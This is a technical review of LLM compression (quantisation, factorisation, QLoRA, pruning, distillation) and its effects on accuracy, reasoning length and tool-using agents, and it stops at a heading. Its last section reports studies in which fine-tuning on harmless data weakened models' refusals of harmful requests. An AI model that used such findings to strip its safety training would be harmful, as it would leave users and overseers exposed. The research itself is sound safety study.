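Google has published a little more about how much quality its models lose to quantisation. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* reports that about 5,000 steps of training, with the original model's predictions as targets, cut the increase in perplexity from 4-bit rounding by 54%. The weights of the 27-billion-parameter version shrank from 54 GB to 14.1 GB. *Gemma 4 QAT models* describes a version of the smallest model that takes up 1 GB in a new format for phones.

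Counathe and colleagues ran ten tests on Google's 4-bit release of Gemma 4 E4B, another small model. The 16-bit model averaged 38.1%. Google's 4-bit version scored 35.6% in Q4_0, a simpler relative of Q4_K, and 34.0% in another format, where QUASAR reached 35.8%. In Q4_0, a good post-training method that weights errors by importance reached 35.2%, so Google's training gained only 0.4 points over it, and QUASAR gained no more than that. Users of these models should therefore expect to lose roughly two to four points on hard tests, whichever training method was used.

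### Low-rank factorisation

Factorisation reduces the count of stored numbers instead of the bits in each. Truncated singular value decomposition splits a matrix W into its simple parts and keeps only the r strongest:

$$W \approx \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top} = U_r V_r^{\top}$$

U_r and V_r are thin matrices, with the strengths s_i multiplied into one of them. If W has n rows and m columns, the two together hold r(n + m) numbers instead of nm. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that is 8,192r instead of 16,777,216, so the matrix shrinks only below rank 2,048, when more than half the directions have been discarded. Halving its size means going down to rank 1,024 and discarding three-quarters of them. The other matrices in Llama-3.1-8B start to shrink after losing a smaller share of their directions. The key and value matrices shrink below rank 819 of 1,024, and the feed-forward matrices below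 rank 3,186 of 4,096. Arithmetic falls in the same proportion as storage, and no special chip is needed to benefit.

LoRA uses the same kind of product to represent an update to the weight matrix W. It can use a low rank because it keeps W in full. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter is under 1% of the matrix's size. Replacing W with a rank-16 factorisation would take just as little space, but it would keep only 16 of the matrix's 4,096 directions, and the model would almost certainly stop working.

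Keeping the strongest parts gives the closest approximation of W, but not necessarily of Wx, which the next step of the calculation uses. A weak direction can matter if the inputs along it are large, so some methods weight the parts by importance. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) compared plain decomposition with two such methods, FWSVD and BASEL, on LLaMA-2 13B and Qwen-2.5 7B, mainly to study how factorisation changes privacy, robustness, ethics and fairness.

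Their "50%" model keeps the parts whose singular values add up to half the total, which does not necessarily make it half the size. If the singular values of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix fell linearly to zero, keeping 50% of the total would take about 1,200 directions and 59% of the original storage. Keeping 70% would take about 1,850 directions and save only about a tenth of the storage.

There is much less evidence on accuracy for factorisation than for quantisation. Asante and colleagues cite studies in which factorised models kept competitive accuracy, but results from related methods are less encouraging. Cutting Llama-2-70B with SliceGPT clearly raised its perplexity, and Low-Rank Clone's smaller version of Qwen2.5-7B lost most of its ability at competition maths. Both methods make the model narrower instead of splitting each matrix in two, so these results are only indirect evidence about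 factorisation. Still, 4-bit rounding makes a model nearly four times smaller with far less damage, so there seems to be little reason to factorise first.

### QLoRA: a 4-bit base with a 16-bit adapter

Fine-tuning a rounded model directly does not work well, because small updates vanish between the levels. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, avoid this by freezing the 4-bit base model and training a LoRA adapter at 16 bits:

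$$y = \mathrm{dequant}(W_{4\text{-bit}})\,x + \tfrac{\alpha}{r}BA\,x$$

For each matrix in turn, the program converts the weights to 16 bits, multiplies, and discards the converted copy. Gradients pass through the frozen weights to B and A, the only matrices that change.

Full fine-tuning of LLaMA-65B takes more than 780 GB of memory, or 12 bytes per weight. QLoRA needs less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit base took 5,048 MB and the adapter 26 MB. Making the adapter several times larger would barely change the total, so there is little reason to keep it small. Dettmers and colleagues found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B only when every layer had adapters.

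Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, so Dettmers and colleagues made the 4-bit base model more accurate with a format called NF4, whose 16 levels each receive about the same number of weights. They also rounded the scaling factors to 8 bits in blocks of 256. This cut the storage for those factors from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.

Dettmers and colleagues report that QLoRA loses no accuracy compared with 16-bit fine-tuning. Most of their direct comparisons with full fine-tuning used models of up to 3 billion weights, so the claim is less certain for larger models. It is also less certain at very low precision, where the rounded base is a poor starting point. LoftQ starts the adapter from the strongest parts of the rounding error, W − Q(W), where Q(W) is the rounded version of the weight matrix W, so the adapter corrects some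 of that error from the start. *CLoQ* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small calibration sample to choose the adapter's starting values, with the clearest gains at 2 bits.

### Merging the adapter and rounding again

A server can keep the 4-bit base and the adapter separate, though any unmerged adapter adds computation. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (2024) states that QLoRA brings no benefit at inference, because the base has to return to 16 bits before the adapter is added. That is true of a merged model, which is four times larger than the 4-bit one, but a server that converts one matrix at a time still saves memory.

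To get a single 4-bit model, the engineer has to merge the adapter into the base and round again, which can undo some of the training. Suppose the rounding levels are 0.1 apart and an original weight of 0.34 became 0.3 in the 4-bit base. The adapter adds 0.03, so the model trained with 0.33. Rounding gives 0.3 again, which erases the update. If the levels stay the same, every change smaller than half the distance between them is lost.

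Merging into the original 16-bit weights is better in this respect, because 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, which rounds to 0.4. If the original weights are spread evenly between levels, about 30% of those given the same update will cross a rounding boundary, so the average change will be 0.03. The drawback is that the adapter was trained on the rounded base, not the original. An adapter that started from the rounding error, as in LoftQ, would add a correction that the original weights don't need.

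How much performance a fine-tuned model loses when its weights are rounded depends on the number of bits. Counathe and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on maths, which raised its average score on five tests from 24.2% to 46.1%. After they rounded its weights with GPTQ, the average was 44.1% at 4 bits, 36.5% at 3 and 0.6% at 2, so the 4-bit model kept about nine-tenths of the gain. They didn't test a merged LoRA adapter, whose changes to individual weights may be smaller and easier for rounding to erase.

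The alternative is to plan for the merge during training. *A survey of low-bit large language models* groups the methods by what they keep in memory and whether they produce a quantised model.

| Approach | Base weights in memory during training | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| QLoRA | 4-bit | A separate adapter, or a merged 16-bit model |
| QA-LoRA | 4-bit | A merged 4-bit model |
| Merging and rounding at every training step | 16-bit | A merged 4-bit model |

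QA-LoRA makes all the weights in a group share one update, so merging the adapter changes only the group's offset and not the stored 4-bit numbers. This restriction gives the adapter less freedom. Xu and colleagues instead quantise the sum of the weights and the adapter, Q(W + BA), in every forward pass and export exactly that, so the released model is the one they trained. On Qwen3.5-9B, a rank-16 adapter used 2.9 times less GPU memory than training all the weights this way, but it was less accurate, and raising the rank did not close the gap. This is probably because rounding errors are scattered across all the directions of a matrix, and a low-rank update can reach only a few of them.

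When a model is released in 4 bits, there may be no 16-bit original to merge an adapter into. LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025) notes that few community tools could train gpt-oss in its native 4-bit format. NVIDIA recommends converting the model to 16 bits, fine-tuning it, and then using quantisation-aware training to return it to 4 bits.

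## Which abilities compressed models lose

In UniComp, von Rad and colleagues compared seven pruning, quantisation and distillation techniques on the same tests, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using over 40 datasets. They pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT, and quantised with AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant. They tested two kinds of distilled model, NVIDIA's Minitron (made from Llama) and Low-Rank Clone (made from Qwen). Each score is the compressed model's accuracy as a percentage of the original's, averaged over a group of tests.

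The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Speed is total throughput relative to the original.

| Version | Knowledge | Reasoning | Languages and bias | Instructions | Speed | Time to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, scattered zeros | 83.7 | 40.2 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 1.02× | 41 seconds |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1 | 30.7 | 51.7 | 43.5 | 1.72× | 41 seconds |
| SparseGPT, scattered zeros | 85.5 | 47.5 | 73.5 | 88.3 | 1.02× | 4 minutes |
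| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 67.7 | 29.9 | 59.4 | 51.8 | 1.75× | 4 minutes |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 99.8 | 87.4 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 0.92× | 17 minutes |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 99.9 | 81.2 | 90.1 | 89.4 | 1.00× | 10 minutes |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 97.2 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 96.5 | 1.33× | 14 minutes |
| Minitron, half the layers | 92.3 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 49.4 | 1.89× | about 140 hours on 256 GPUs |
| Minitron, narrower | 95.1 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 44.7 | 1.65× | about 120 hours on 256 GPUs |

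Every quantised version beat every pruned or distilled one in all four groups of tests. The 4-bit versions were also smaller, at 36% of the original's size, compared with 57% for the Minitrons and about 56% for a half-pruned model if it were stored in a format that leaves out the zeros. The Minitron with half the layers is the fastest version, but each Minitron took an estimated 30,000 GPU-hours or more to make. The Minitrons' reasoning and instruction scores are probably too low, because NVIDIA released them without instruction tuning.

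Qwen2.5-7B lost less from the same treatment. With Wanda, it kept 90% on knowledge and 79% on reasoning, and with AWQ, it kept 99% and 95%. Low-Rank Clone lost little knowledge but kept only 57% on reasoning.

### Facts, common sense and calculation

Von Rad and colleagues use the term "knowledge bias" for the tendency of compressed models to keep facts but lose reasoning. Their averages include points a model could earn by guessing. Subtracting the guessing score from each multiple-choice test lowers the knowledge score of a model with half its weights pruned by Wanda from 84% to about 72%, and its reasoning score from 40% to about 10%. This widens the gap between the two scores from 44 to about 62 percentage points.

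The knowledge group also mixes common sense, which survived pruning well, with factual knowledge, which did not. After the same correction, the Wanda model kept 80% of its score on HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and 85% on PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks. It kept only 43% on MMLU, which covers school and university subjects.

### Other languages and instructions

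The column for languages and bias averages two very different tests. Global-MMLU-Lite has knowledge questions in English and 14 other languages, while BBQ tests in English whether a model relies on stereotypes. SmoothQuant's score of 81.9 is low mostly because of BBQ, since the model kept 92% of its accuracy on the language questions.

Pruning and distillation hurt other languages more than English. The Wanda version of Llama kept 84% of its English score and 72% of its average in the other 14 languages. The narrower Minitron kept 92% and 74%. AWQ kept 96% and 97%, so not all compression hurts other languages more.

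Von Rad and colleagues found that compression caused no consistent extra loss in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the original Llama averaged 47% on their five low-resource languages, where guessing gives 25%, so it had little ability to lose. After correcting for guessing, the model pruned with Wanda kept about 57% of its ability in high-resource languages and 30% in low-resource ones. The 4-bit versions show no such gap.

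The instruction-following scores are noisy because the test, IFBench, has 300 prompts and the original Llama got only 28% of them right. GPTQ's score of 89 means nine fewer correct answers than the original, which could easily be chance. The losses are clear only for the 2:4 pruned models and the Minitrons, which got 12% to 15% right.

### The text used for calibration

Pruning programs usually calibrate on general web text. Von Rad and colleagues instead used training examples from GSM8K, MATH and the science question set ARC. When SparseGPT removed half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, this change raised the pruned model's accuracy on GSM8K from 36.9% to 55.0%, compared with 76.8% for the unpruned model. It also raised the pruned Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the competition problems in MATH-500 from 43.2% to 59.0%.

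Some of the gain may come from calibrating on the same kinds of questions as the tests. But Llama's MMLU score also rose, from 48.3% to 56.9%, although the new sample contained no MMLU questions. Much of the damage from pruning therefore came from removing the wrong weights, and better calibration text could have avoided it. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that this is because researchers have mostly judged new methods by perplexity on general text and by knowledge tests, so the methods that became popular are good at preserving performance on those measures.

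The same change of calibration text did not help AWQ at 4 bits. Reasoning scores rose on some tests and fell on others, and Qwen2.5-7B's HellaSwag accuracy fell from 79.6% to 54.7%. Calibration text mattered a great deal with GPTQ at 3 bits. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) calibrated a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, on different samples. Its average accuracy was 28% with encyclopedia text and 65% with maths solutions written by the original model. These results are compatible with those for AWQ because a 4-bit model has less lost accuracy to recover, and AWQ uses only the average size of each input from the sample. Calibration text should resemble the model's future work, but other abilities are worth testing afterwards.

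### How few bits a model can stand

*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent evaluation of quantisation, covering 76 configurations with over 800 evaluations on 11 tests. It rounded only the weights and corrected the scores for guessing. The table shows the percentage of their original ability that Alibaba's Qwen3 models kept with GPTQ.

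| Bits per weight | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

Rounding weights to 8 bits caused no measurable loss in performance. Rounding to 4 bits caused little loss in models with at least 4 billion weights, and at 2 bits every model collapsed. The choice of method matters most between 4 and 3 bits. The median loss over that step was 44 percentage points for plain rounding, 13 for GPTQ, 11 for AWQ and 6 for SPQR, which stores the hardest-to-round weights separately, at higher precision.

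Quantisation damages a different mix of abilities than pruning does. At 3 bits, the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights kept 90% of its common sense and 77% of both its knowledge and its reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues explain these differences with a signal-to-noise ratio. Take one row of weights w, the rounding error e in that row, and an input x. The correct output is w·x, and rounding adds an error of e·x. If u and v are the directions of w and e, and E is the average over the inputs of a task, the ratio splits into three parts:

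$$\frac{E[(w\cdot x)^2]}{E[(e\cdot x)^2]} = \frac{|w|^2}{|e|^2}\;\cdot\;\frac{E[(u\cdot x)^2]}{E[(v\cdot x)^2]}$$

The first fraction is the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors, and it falls as the number of bits falls. In the second fraction, the numerator measures how strongly the task's inputs line up with the weights, and the denominator measures how strongly they line up with the errors. Both depend on the task, so the same 3-bit model can do well on one test and badly on another. They also help explain why methods differ. AWQ's rounding errors were fairly small, but the inputs lined up with them more strongly. GPTQ made larger errors, which fits its approach of making errors cancel out.

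The ratio tracks accuracy well among versions of the same model. The version with the higher ratio kept more ability in 98% of comparisons when the two differed only in the number of bits, and in 87% to 89% when they differed only in method. For models of different sizes, the figure was 88% to 89% with some ways of averaging the ratio but 48%, no better than chance, with another, so the explanation is less secure there.

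### Larger models usually lose less

According to Zhou and colleagues, large models lose less ability under compression partly because each layer introduces less error and partly because the error grows less as it passes through later layers. They cite an earlier comparison of two Llama-3.1 models at 3 bits, in which the 8-billion-weight model fell from 73.7% to 59.2% on five tests and the 70-billion-weight model fell from 79.0% to 77.0%.

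Pruning also harms smaller models more. Von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Qwen3 models with Wanda. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 41% to 5% in the 0.6-billion-weight model, from 88% to 63% in the 8-billion model, and from 89% to 79% in the 14-billion model. The 32-billion model doesn't fit this pattern, but its results look faulty. It scored only 72% before pruning, less than the 4-billion model, and SparseGPT reduced its score to 1% while Wanda did no harm.

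Average scores can hide how much small models lose on hard problems. On MATH-500, 4-bit AWQ quantization lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by about 3 points (75.6% to 72.2%) and Qwen2.5-3B's by about 20 (67.4% to 47.8%).

Mixture-of-experts models might be an exception. Quantising Qwen3-30B-A3B with GPTQ raised its perplexity from 6.1 to 8.1, and von Rad and colleagues suggest that current quantisation methods suit this design poorly. But when Lian and colleagues quantised the reasoning version of the model to 4 bits, its average accuracy on six reasoning tests fell only from 74.8% to 74.6%. Task accuracy is the better guide to which abilities a model loses, although the two teams used different versions and settings.

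Few controlled comparisons cover models with more than 70 billion weights. The best evidence above that size comes from MiniMax M2.7, a 230-billion-weight model that lost 0.3 points with plain 4-bit rounding.

### Predicting the loss in advance

An engineer could avoid a lot of testing if a formula predicted how much a given amount of compression would hurt. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* fits such formulas to changes in log loss. For pruning by magnitude, the loss on maths and code rises along a smooth curve:

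$$\Delta L = A\left(\frac{1-d}{0.3}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here d is the share of weights that remain, A is the rise in loss when 30% are removed, and γ sets how steeply the loss grows. With γ = 2, for example, removing 15% of the weights would raise the loss a quarter as much as removing 30%. The study estimates A from the model's size, its original log loss and the amount of text it was pretrained on. Maths and code each have one γ for the whole model family, so a few measurements per model are enough to fit the curve. Loss on questions that require combining several facts followed no common curve and even fell at some pruning levels.

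With quantisation, the loss jumps once the number of bits gets too low, and the bit count at which it jumps depends on the group size. A smooth formula fits this jump badly. Interpolating between measured settings instead cut the prediction error on maths for untested group sizes from 0.333 to 0.065 nats.

The pruning formula's fitted constants do not carry over between model families. The study fitted them on the Pythia models and applied them unchanged to OLMo-2, another family of research models, where the predictions were wrong by 0.4 to 1.9 nats, more than most of the losses an engineer would want to predict. Refitting on OLMo-2 reduced the error to about 0.02 nats. This is probably because size, pretraining text and original loss do not capture how importance is spread among the weights, which depends on how the developer trained the model. Constants fitted for magnitude pruning were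 also off by 0.19 to 0.27 nats for Wanda on the same Pythia models. Wanda removes different weights, so pruning 30% of them does less damage than magnitude pruning does. Only the shape of the curve transfers, so anyone using the formula on a new family has to compress and measure several of its models first.

A simple rule for choosing a method did nearly as well as the formulas. The study compared pruned, quantised and distilled candidates on four models at a range of storage budgets. On maths and code, no candidate beat the best quantised one by more than 0.047 nats. Distilled models had a much lower loss on questions that combine several facts, but they were no better at producing the exact answer than before distillation.

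### The order of the steps

Engineers who combine compression methods have to choose an order. Chhawri and colleagues tried six orders of pruning, distillation and 4-bit quantisation on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights. When another step followed quantisation, they converted the weights back to 16 bits for that step and quantised them again at the end. All six compressed models are 1.6 GB, compared with 5.9 GB for the original and 2.0 GB for quantisation alone. An AI judge scored quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

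| Order | Perplexity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.42 | 0.83 |
| Quantise only | 3.96 | 0.54 |
| Prune, distil, quantise | 5.05 | 0.73 |
| Distil, prune, quantise | 5.55 | 0.64 |
| Prune, quantise, distil | 5.60 | 0.61 |
| Quantise, distil, prune | 24.07 | 0.08 |
| Quantise, prune, distil | 34.49 | 0.06 |
| Distil, quantise, prune | 53.37 | 0.15 |

In all three failures, the model was quantised before it was pruned. Chhawri and colleagues blame the early quantisation, which they say destroys information that later training needs. But distilling after quantisation worked when the model had already been pruned, so the problem seems to be pruning a quantised model. Quantisation may make it harder to tell which neurons matter, though the study did not test this.

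The evidence is thin because it comes from one small model without repeated runs. Oddly, the best combination scored well above quantisation alone on quality, despite a worse perplexity and fewer weights. The higher score may come from distillation or from noise in the judge's marks. Pruning before quantising is still sensible, but the extra steps saved only 0.4 GB.

### Longer chains of reasoning

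Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so the computation they need depends on how much they write. Lian and colleagues measured accuracy and reasoning length on six tests of maths, code and science. The table shows average accuracy, with the change in reasoning length in brackets.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 72.5% | 74.8% |
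| GPTQ, 4 bits | 71.6% (+12%) | 74.6% (+4%) |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 73.2% (+8%) | 74.1% (+14%) |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 67.1% (+49%) | 74.7% (+19%) |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 45.7% (+276%) | 68.4% (+33%) |

At 4 bits, the models kept their accuracy but generated more text, which can cancel the gain in speed. The 4-bit software generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit version, but on BBH, a set of mixed reasoning puzzles, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds, compared with 285 for the original. The extra text often repeated or rechecked earlier steps.

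Most of the tests behind these averages had 100 questions, and one had 30, so a difference of a point or two means little. At 3 bits with AWQ, the small model averaged 49,600 tokens on short programming tasks, compared with 4,700 for the original. That looks more like endless repetition than longer thinking. Lian and colleagues always had the model choose its most likely next token, which can encourage loops. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that many evaluations mix the effects of quantisation with those of prompt format, decoding settings and length limits.

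Across 28 pairs of models and quantisation settings in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), the models that lost the most accuracy also tended to write the longest reasoning chains (a rank correlation of −0.73). The study suggests that the extra reasoning causes some of the errors, but the same correlation would appear if damaged models went wrong first and then kept searching for an answer.

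Telling the model to write less is not a reliable fix. When Lian and colleagues instructed the 4-bit Qwen3-4B not to restate things, its reasoning on programming tasks became 30% shorter, but accuracy fell from 90% to 81%. Quantisation-aware training worked better. A 3-bit model trained this way reached 68% with 9,500 tokens per answer, close to the original's 73% with 8,500.

### Agents that use tools

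An agent can recover from some of its own mistakes because it works in a loop, calling tools, reading the results and trying again. This makes damage from compression harder to see in the final score. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six Gemma and Qwen models with 9 to 35 billion weights on τ²-bench, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer. Storing the weights in 4 bits did not significantly change the success rate in any of ten combinations of model and task type, each with 456 conversations.

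On telecom tasks, 19.5% of Gemma-4-31B's tool calls were to tools it did not have when its weights were 16-bit, and 38.3% were when its weights were 4-bit. Its success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with a limit of two failures, the gap in success rate grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. A company whose systems tolerate few errors would therefore see a larger loss than the benchmark shows.

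Quantisation mostly made existing errors more frequent. The 4-bit Gemma model invented the same tool names as the original, about 2.5 times as often. Qwen-3.6 models rarely made this mistake at either 16 or 4 bits. But high error rates at 16 bits did not always rise much, since another Gemma model started at 19.3% and rose only slightly. At 8 bits, none of the models got significantly worse.

Compression can also change how coding agents work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave four coding models 115 competition problems and let them run and revise their programs. Before compression, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running it, counted over three runs. With AWQ at 4 bits, it solved none without running code and 25 after, so its total was almost the same.

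Mehboob and colleagues found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, but the models solved so few problems that the test could easily miss a real loss. The accuracy of the Qwen model with 32 billion weights fell from 13.9% to 10.7% with AWQ and 11.0% with GPTQ, so it solved about a fifth fewer problems. All six quantised Qwen versions scored below their originals. The largest model lost the most, contrary to the usual pattern, though chance could explain the difference.

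It is also hard to say which of an agent's mistakes are due to rounding. In *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped 4-bit Qwen3 agents at the first point where the 16-bit version would have used its tools differently, substituted the 16-bit model's action, and let the 4-bit agent continue. This changed the outcome of 15% to 21% of the tasks, but about as many went from success to failure as from failure to success. Substituting an action from a second 4-bit version, calibrated on a different sample of the same data, changed about as many outcomes. Much of the difference between a 4-bit agent and its original is therefore ordinary variation.

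Compression below 4 bits causes clear losses. Letting the 16-bit model take over partway through a task from a 3-bit Qwen3-8B made with plain rounding raised success by 18 points. In Lian and colleagues' test of multi-step tool use, Qwen3-4B fell from 52.1% to 50.9% at 4 bits and to 31.4% at 3 bits. The much larger Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 55.9% to 54.1% and then to 47.3%.

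## Safety and fairness after parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Developers usually train a chat model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud, before they release it. A company that then fine-tunes the model on its own customer conversations can accidentally undo that training. Small adapters usually do less damage than full fine-tuning, but the size of the difference depends on the base model, the training data and, to an uncomfortable degree, how researchers measure it.

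### How harmless data weakens refusals

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. According to Taraghi and colleagues, Qi's team also reported that some PEFT methods might be even more disruptive. In 2024, other researchers found that some harmless examples do more damage than others because they push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises the explanations that followed. Refusal training may act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights, and either would make it easy to disturb.

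In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers with no harmful content. They then gave the models the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a test from Qi's team, and counted the answers that an AI judge rated unsafe. The table also gives the models' MMLU scores.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe answers | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe answers | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
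|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

LoRA's protection had largely disappeared on Llama after 5,000 examples, but not on Qwen. It also depended on which version of the model was fine-tuned. Guo and colleagues gave one copy of Llama extra safety training on 256 examples, after which it declined every request in the test. LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples then raised its rate of unsafe answers to 24.5%, ten times the rate for ordinary Llama.

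The comparison probably makes LoRA look better than it is. LoRA's learning rate was only four times that of full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines found that ten times worked best. The LoRA run on 100 examples lasted only about 20 updates, so the adapter may have learned little. Full fine-tuning was also unusually destructive, leaving Llama at 28% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. Few companies would deploy such a model.

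Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests, and that training disturbs only the late computation that turns recognition into a refusal. Their best evidence is that a few examples of refusals repaired the models. Ten brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. They also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 97% of the preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the last layer's output almost fully determines the next token, whatever caused the damage.

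They also tested the 2024 explanation by training on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety training. Llama still gave unsafe answers to 53% or 67% of requests, depending on how they chose the examples, compared with 76% after training on 100 random examples. Screening the data therefore helps only a little.

### Four methods on four base models

Taraghi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of PEFT methods. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with LoRA, IA3, prompt tuning and P-tuning, using about 20,800 conversations from one of two popular datasets. They varied the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the data), and trained some models with DPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Three runs of each setting produced 264 models. They discarded 10 that produced invalid probabilities and 19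 that could no longer hold a sensible conversation, which left 235.

Taraghi and colleagues measured safety on HEx-PHI, which has 30 requests in each of 11 categories of harm. They used Llama Guard 2, a Meta model, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. Safety fell by 2.6 points on average, which was not statistically significant, but the methods differed a great deal. P-tuning lowered safety in all 11 categories and prompt tuning in seven, while LoRA and IA3 each raised it in six. The researchers describe both gains as significant, but in their tests only IA3's was (LoRA's p-value was 0.059).

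The base model mattered about as much as the method. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave safe answers to 93.9% of the requests, Gemma to 92.1%, Qwen to 83.9% and Mistral, which its developer released without specific safety training, to 55.2%. Gemma got worse in every category. Mistral varied the most. LoRA and IA3 often made it safer, while P-tuning caused its largest drops. Much of LoRA's average gain therefore seems to come from Mistral, which had the most room to improve.

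Llama looked the most stable, but this is partly because Taraghi and colleagues discarded broken models, including at least 15 of the 18 prompt-tuned Llama models. Removing them makes sense when the question is what people would deploy, but it leaves very little evidence on how prompt tuning affects Llama's safety.

Safety before fine-tuning also shaped the results by category. Child abuse and adult content, which had some of the steepest falls, were among the safest categories beforehand, at 98% and 92% on average, so they had little room to improve. Malware, the only category that improved significantly, started at 68%. Still, a company would least expect a drop in a category where a model had been nearly perfect, and an overall average hides it.

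In a follow-up on one dataset, Taraghi and colleagues varied the size of the LoRA adapters and the number of trained vectors in the prompt methods. The table gives average changes from the base models in percentage points. The fairness columns show accuracy on questions about social groups, without and with the evidence needed to answer.

| Method | Safety | Fairness accuracy, no evidence | Fairness accuracy, clear evidence |
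|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 4 | +4.9 | −5.9 | +0.2 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | +7.1 | −6.0 | −8.1 |
| IA3 | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | −6.3 | −9.4 | −12.5 |
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | −13.2 | −32.8 | −24.3 |
| P-tuning, 20 vectors | −15.3 | −21.6 | −9.6 |
| P-tuning, 50 vectors | +2.3 | −24.0 | −19.3 |
| P-tuning, 100 vectors | +2.6 | −22.3 | −18.1 |

The main experiments all used 20 vectors, the setting at which P-tuning did worst. With 50 or 100, P-tuning slightly improved safety on average. Taraghi and colleagues conclude that these settings change the size of the effects but not the ranking of the methods. That holds for fairness, but the finding that P-tuning harms safety seems to depend on the number of vectors. Their tests covered only four base models, too few to show whether the difference was more than chance.

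The follow-up also used a low learning rate, 0.00002, so the trained vectors may have barely moved from their starting values, as they probably did in PEFT-Bench. If so, the models were responding to largely arbitrary vectors placed before each request. IA3's fairness scores were unchanged to three decimal places, possibly because the method hardly changed the models.

### What happened to fairness

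Taraghi and colleagues measured fairness with BBQ-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions covering nine dimensions, including age, religion, nationality and disability. They corrected or removed 232 faulty questions, which left 15,876. A typical item describes a boy and a girl talking to the teacher after a maths class, and asks who is bad at maths. Without more information, the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the boy is struggling and the girl finds the class too easy.

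Accuracy shows how often the model chooses the right option. A separate bias score shows which way it leans when it names someone:

$$\text{bias} = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotyped}}}{n_{\text{named}}} - 1$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions that lack evidence. It says "unknown" 60 times, picks the stereotyped person 24 times and the other person 16 times. The bias among the 40 answers that pick a person is 2 × 24/40 − 1 = 0.2. For questions without evidence, this score is multiplied by the share of wrong answers, 0.4, which gives 0.08.

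Fine-tuning made the models more likely to name someone when a question gave no evidence for an answer. Accuracy on these questions fell by 13 points or more in a quarter of the models, and it fell most overall on questions about sexual orientation and nationality. The bias score on the same questions did not change significantly, so the extra guesses did not clearly lean towards stereotypes. Qwen, which answered 95% of these questions correctly before fine-tuning, lost the least accuracy. LoRA reduced accuracy significantly, but IA3 did not.

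LoRA raised safety on average but lowered fairness accuracy in the same models. A company that tests only whether its adapted model still refuses harmful requests would miss the drop in fairness accuracy.

To test whether conversational data had caused the declines, Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned another 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. These models were less safe than the base models and less accurate on questions without evidence. Their overall safety did not differ significantly from that of matching models trained on conversations.

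### Harm that rises and then recedes

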